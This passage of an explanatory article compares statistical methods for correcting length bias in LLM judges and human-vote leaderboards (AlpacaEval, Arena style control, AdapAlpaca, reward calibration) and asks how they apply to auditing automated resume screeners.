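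The corrected ranking also agreed better with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, and the rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and agreement with voters is an imperfect measure if the voters also prefer long answers.

The method's weak point is φ, which the regression estimates from whether a model does better on requests where its answers are longer relative to the baseline's. If those longer answers also contain more useful content, φ includes the value of that content, and the correction removes that value along with any bias.

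Dubois and colleagues demonstrate an extreme version of this problem. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost, and the unadjusted win rate was 3.7%. But the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the predicted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

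A simpler correction did worse on this test. It averages a model's win rate among answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate among shorter ones. Truncation raised this score by 40.8 points, probably because a handful of intact answers then counted for half of the average.

Researchers have since begun training models to score well on the length-controlled version. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, on preference data and raised its length-controlled win rate from 47.0% to 70.5%. GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, gets 50% by definition. The same training lowered Gemma's average score on eight other benchmarks from 63.7 to 58.3, so a high win rate is not good evidence that a model is better overall. Researchers still use the benchmark, mainly to compare training methods. Wizwand's *Chat on AlpacaEval Length Controlled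 (test)*, a list of published results, includes scores from May 2026 for models with about eight billion parameters.

### Style control for human votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has applied the same idea to people's votes since August 2024, when LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control". The site's ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, and the probability that model A beats model B is the sigmoid of the difference in their strengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The length difference is

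(tokens in A − tokens in B) ÷ (tokens in A + tokens in B)

so that 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (0.02). Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, which fits a separate length effect for each model, this one has a single length effect for all of them.

Length mattered far more than formatting. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar pattern on the company's own voting site, where an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

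These shifts do not establish that voters were biased. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational and that longer answers may really be better. They give the example of a reasoning question, where showing the steps makes an answer both longer and more useful. They planned randomised trials to measure how much of the effect is due to length.

Arena's text ranking now applies style control by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena also publishes uncorrected rankings for text, images, search and documents, so readers can see how much the correction changes the results. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the regression to emojis and emotional tone. In May 2026 Arena used the same method to correct for two other biases, one of which was a tendency to favour the answer on the left.

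For search, however, the operators made the uncorrected ranking the default in August 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. A length effect estimated on one kind of document can therefore be wrong for another, and none of these estimates should be applied to resumes.

### Comparing answers of matched length

A tester can also avoid estimating a length effect by comparing only answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues take this approach in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, starting from a theory of why long answers win. They divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

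quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on traits such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it grows with the number of words. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer adds to what the request already determines.

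To test desirability, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of loosely related detail, while keeping information mass close to that of its ordinary answers. Each type lost to the ordinary answers more than half the time, while answers written to be especially relevant or logical won more than half the time. Pasting the ordinary answer three times also brought the win rate below 50%, although it tripled the length. To test information mass, they asked for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. Both win rate and information mass rose from concise to ordinary to detailed answers.

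Hu and colleagues conclude that length influences the judge mainly through information. Their experiments only partly support this. The concise and detailed answers differed in both length and information, so either could explain the win rates. Tripling an answer by repeating it adds no information, but the repetition is an obvious fault, like the duplicated lists in the 2023 test of judges. Fluently restating the same facts at greater length would have been a better test and is closer to how people pad resumes.

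Their matched benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five reference answers to each AlpacaEval request. GPT-4 wrote one for each 200-word band, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. A 350-word answer is compared with the reference in the 200–400 band. The researchers also had people judge answers that GPT-4 wrote under three prompts. One prompt, "quality enhancement", asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The table gives the win rates in percent.

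| Prompt | People, original reference | Judge, original reference | Length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rate differs from people's votes on the original pairs by 7 to 24 points, whereas the judge and people differ by only about one point on matched pairs. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But the length-controlled rate estimates what would happen at equal length, so it need not match votes on answers of unequal length. It is fairer to compare it with people's votes on the matched pairs, from which it differs by about 6, 2 and 10 points. Those errors are still clearly larger than the one-point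 difference from matching, but much smaller than the gaps on the original pairs.

The table also shows that people chose the concise answer over the original reference even less often than the judge did. Either people have a similar length bias to the judge's, or the concise answers had lost something that both favored.

Matching answers by length can show how much of an improvement depends on length. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, raised the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.2 points on AdapAlpaca, where the reference answers are similar in length to the model's. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the gain therefore remained after matching.

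The method assumes that GPT-4 can write a reference at any length without otherwise making it better or worse. The bands are also wide, so a 30-word answer may be compared with one of 190 words. Matching by length, like writing test resumes to equal length, cannot show whether a second page helps.

### Subtracting the average reward at each length

Post-hoc reward calibration corrects the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. Huang and colleagues assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

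reward = true reward + bias(length)

The method estimates the bias by local regression. For each answer, it takes the answers nearest in length and fits a straight line of reward against length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers whose rewards are far from the line. The line's value at the answer's own length is the typical reward for that length, and the method subtracts it from the answer's reward. Because the estimated relationship between length and reward can be curved, the method can handle a reward model that favours longer answers up to a point and penalises them beyond it.

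Suppose answer A has 1,800 characters and a reward of 2.1, and answer B has 900 characters and a reward of 1.8. If answers of A's length typically get 1.5 and answers of B's length typically get 0.9, subtracting these typical rewards gives calibrated rewards of 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. B now ranks higher because A's original lead of 0.3 was smaller than the 0.6 expected from the difference in length.

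Huang and colleagues tested this kind of adjustment on 33 reward models, using the 2,985 answer pairs of RewardBench. Local regression alone raised the models' scores by 2.93 points on average. Their best version, which added a fixed penalty for every character, raised them by 3.11 points. No model lost much more than a point with either version. Local regression also reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02.

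The researchers also applied the method to AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. It raised the judge's agreement with an early 2024 Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.927 to 0.974, while length-controlled AlpacaEval raised it to 0.975. Both methods improved agreement with Arena's August 2024 ranking by less than 0.01, but they improved agreement with Arena's length-corrected version of that ranking by about 0.05. So part of the apparent success of these corrections depends on whether the human votes used to check them were similarly corrected.

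Calibration relies on the strong assumption that answers of every length are equally good on average. RewardBench violates it, because the shorter answer is correct in 60% of pairs. A correction that lowers the scores of long answers relative to short ones therefore has an advantage on this benchmark. Subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias worked even better, with an average gain of 3.14 points for local regression alone. On a benchmark where the longer answer was usually correct, the same subtraction could lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest adjusting how much to subtract when the user knows how length and quality are related, but with resumes that relationship is usually part of what the employer wants to find out.

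### A slope without a bias

None of these methods transfers directly to resumes. In AlpacaEval, each model writes 805 answers of varying length, so the regression can separate the model's effect on the score from the effect of length. An applicant usually submits one resume for a job, so a regression cannot separate the applicant's effect from that of length. The analyst has to replace the model term with some measure of qualifications, such as years of relevant experience or a recruiter's checklist.

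Without a measure of qualifications, even an unbiased screener can appear to reward length. Suppose the screener's score depends only on qualifications and rises by 1 for each standard deviation of qualifications. If length is also measured in standard deviations and its correlation with qualifications is 0.5, a regression of score on length alone has a slope of 0.5, entirely because stronger candidates write more.

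Adding a perfect measure of qualifications to the regression would reduce the length effect to zero. Real measures contain errors. A checklist may miss an unusual qualification, and "five years' experience" may describe quite different work. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects true differences between candidates. When the errors are random, the length effect that the regression finds is

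r × (1 − reliability) ÷ (1 − reliability × r²)

where r is the correlation between length and true qualifications. With r at 0.5 and a reliability of 0.7, this is 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.25), or about 0.18. The true effect is still zero.

| Reliability of the qualification measure | Length effect in the regression |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

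The false effect arises because length still correlates with qualifications that the measure missed. If two applicants have the same checklist result, the one with the longer resume is, on average, slightly better qualified than the checklist indicates. The screener reads the whole resume and scores that applicant higher. The regression attributes the difference to length because it has no other variable to explain it.

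Suppose one standard deviation of qualifications is worth 10 points and one standard deviation of length is 200 words. The regression would then estimate that every 200 extra words add 1.8 points to a resume's score, although the screener gives no points for length. More data would not remove this error. With 1,000 applicants and no other noise in the scores, the false effect would be about ten standard errors from zero, and an analyst would report it as highly significant.

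An analyst who knows the reliability can correct for it, but the result is sensitive to errors in that figure. If the analyst in this example assumed a reliability of 0.8 when the true figure was 0.7, a false length effect of 0.08 would remain. Assuming 0.6 would instead produce a false length penalty of 0.12.

The errors may not be random either. Suppose recruiters rate the candidates' qualifications after reading the same resumes, and give an extra 0.2 for each standard deviation of length. A screener with the same bias will then appear unbiased, and an unbiased screener will appear to penalise length by the same amount. The same problem arises when researchers judge an automated grader against human essay grades.

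### Subtracting too much

The opposite error is to treat everything correlated with length as bias. If an employer applied post-hoc calibration to the unbiased screener above, the method would find the slope of 0.5 and remove it from the scores. Of two equally qualified applicants, the one whose resume was a standard deviation longer would then score half a unit lower. The correction would introduce a bias towards brevity and make the ranking less accurate, reducing the correlation between score and qualifications from 1 to 0.87.

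Applicants with more relevant experience would lose the most from calibration, which subtracts the typical score for a resume's length. Suppose that, among applicants for a payroll job, 400-word resumes typically score 60 and 800-word resumes typically score 70. An applicant with fifteen years in payroll submits 800 words and scores 74, while one with two years submits 400 words and scores 66. Their adjusted scores are 4 and 6 respectively, so the less experienced applicant moves ahead. This happens because calibration compares each applicant with people who wrote about as much, and people who write 800 words tend to have long careers.

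Outside hiring, Scale AI's ranking of language models may also over-adjust. Its regression can also control for loading time, since voters seemed to prefer slower answers. With that control alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from second place to seventh. But reasoning takes time, and Scale AI found that the reasoning versions of Claude did better on difficult prompts. If slower answers are sometimes better because the model reasoned first, controlling for loading time removes part of the quality the ranking is meant to measure.

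An analyst can also understate a real length bias by controlling for too many variables. Padding often repeats terms from the job advertisement, and a screener may reward the repetitions. If the regression includes a count of those terms, the count absorbs that part of the reward and the length effect looks smaller. An applicant deciding whether to pad a resume wants the total effect, so the count should be left out. A developer looking for the cause may want to include it, to separate the effect of length from that of repeated terms.

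### When the scores are not enough

Each method replaces an experiment with an assumption, and each assumption has a particular weakness when the documents are resumes.

| Method | What it must assume | Difficulty with resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | A model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, given the request | Each applicant usually submits only one resume |
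| Style control | Nothing outside the regression raises both length and quality | Experience raises both |
| Length-matched comparison | A writer can change an answer's length without otherwise changing its quality | Shortening a long career removes facts |
| Post-hoc calibration | Average quality is the same at every length | Stronger candidates may write more |
| Regression on measured qualifications | The measure has no errors, or errors of a known size that are unrelated to length | Checklists and ratings miss things, and raters may favour length |

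An employer can't tell from the scores alone whether these assumptions hold. A length effect of 0.18 could come from an unbiased screener and a checklist with a reliability of 0.7, or from a biased screener and a perfect checklist. The weak correlations between resume length and score that Tan and colleagues reported in March 2026 are ambiguous in the same way. An employer who needs to know whether a screener rewards padding should therefore run an experiment that varies length and qualifications independently, if the screener accepts test resumes.

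Regression is still useful when an experiment is impossible, such as when a regulator has only the records of a system that the employer has stopped using. The analyst can then calculate how unreliable the qualification measure would have to be to explain the result. In the standardised example, random error could account for a length effect of 0.30 only if the measure's reliability were about 0.47 or lower. If recruiters' ratings of the same candidates agree much better than that, and the raters did not see the length of the resumes, at least some of the effect is probably real.

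The employer can also find the right amount to subtract by running an experiment. Suppose padding the payroll resumes from 400 words to 800, with the facts unchanged, raises their scores by three points on average. The employer can then subtract three points from the experienced applicant's 74, instead of the ten-point difference between typical long and short resumes. The scores become 71 and 66, which keeps the two applicants in the right order. This works only if padding has about the same effect on strong and weak candidates, and the employer has to measure the effect again whenever the vendor changes the model.
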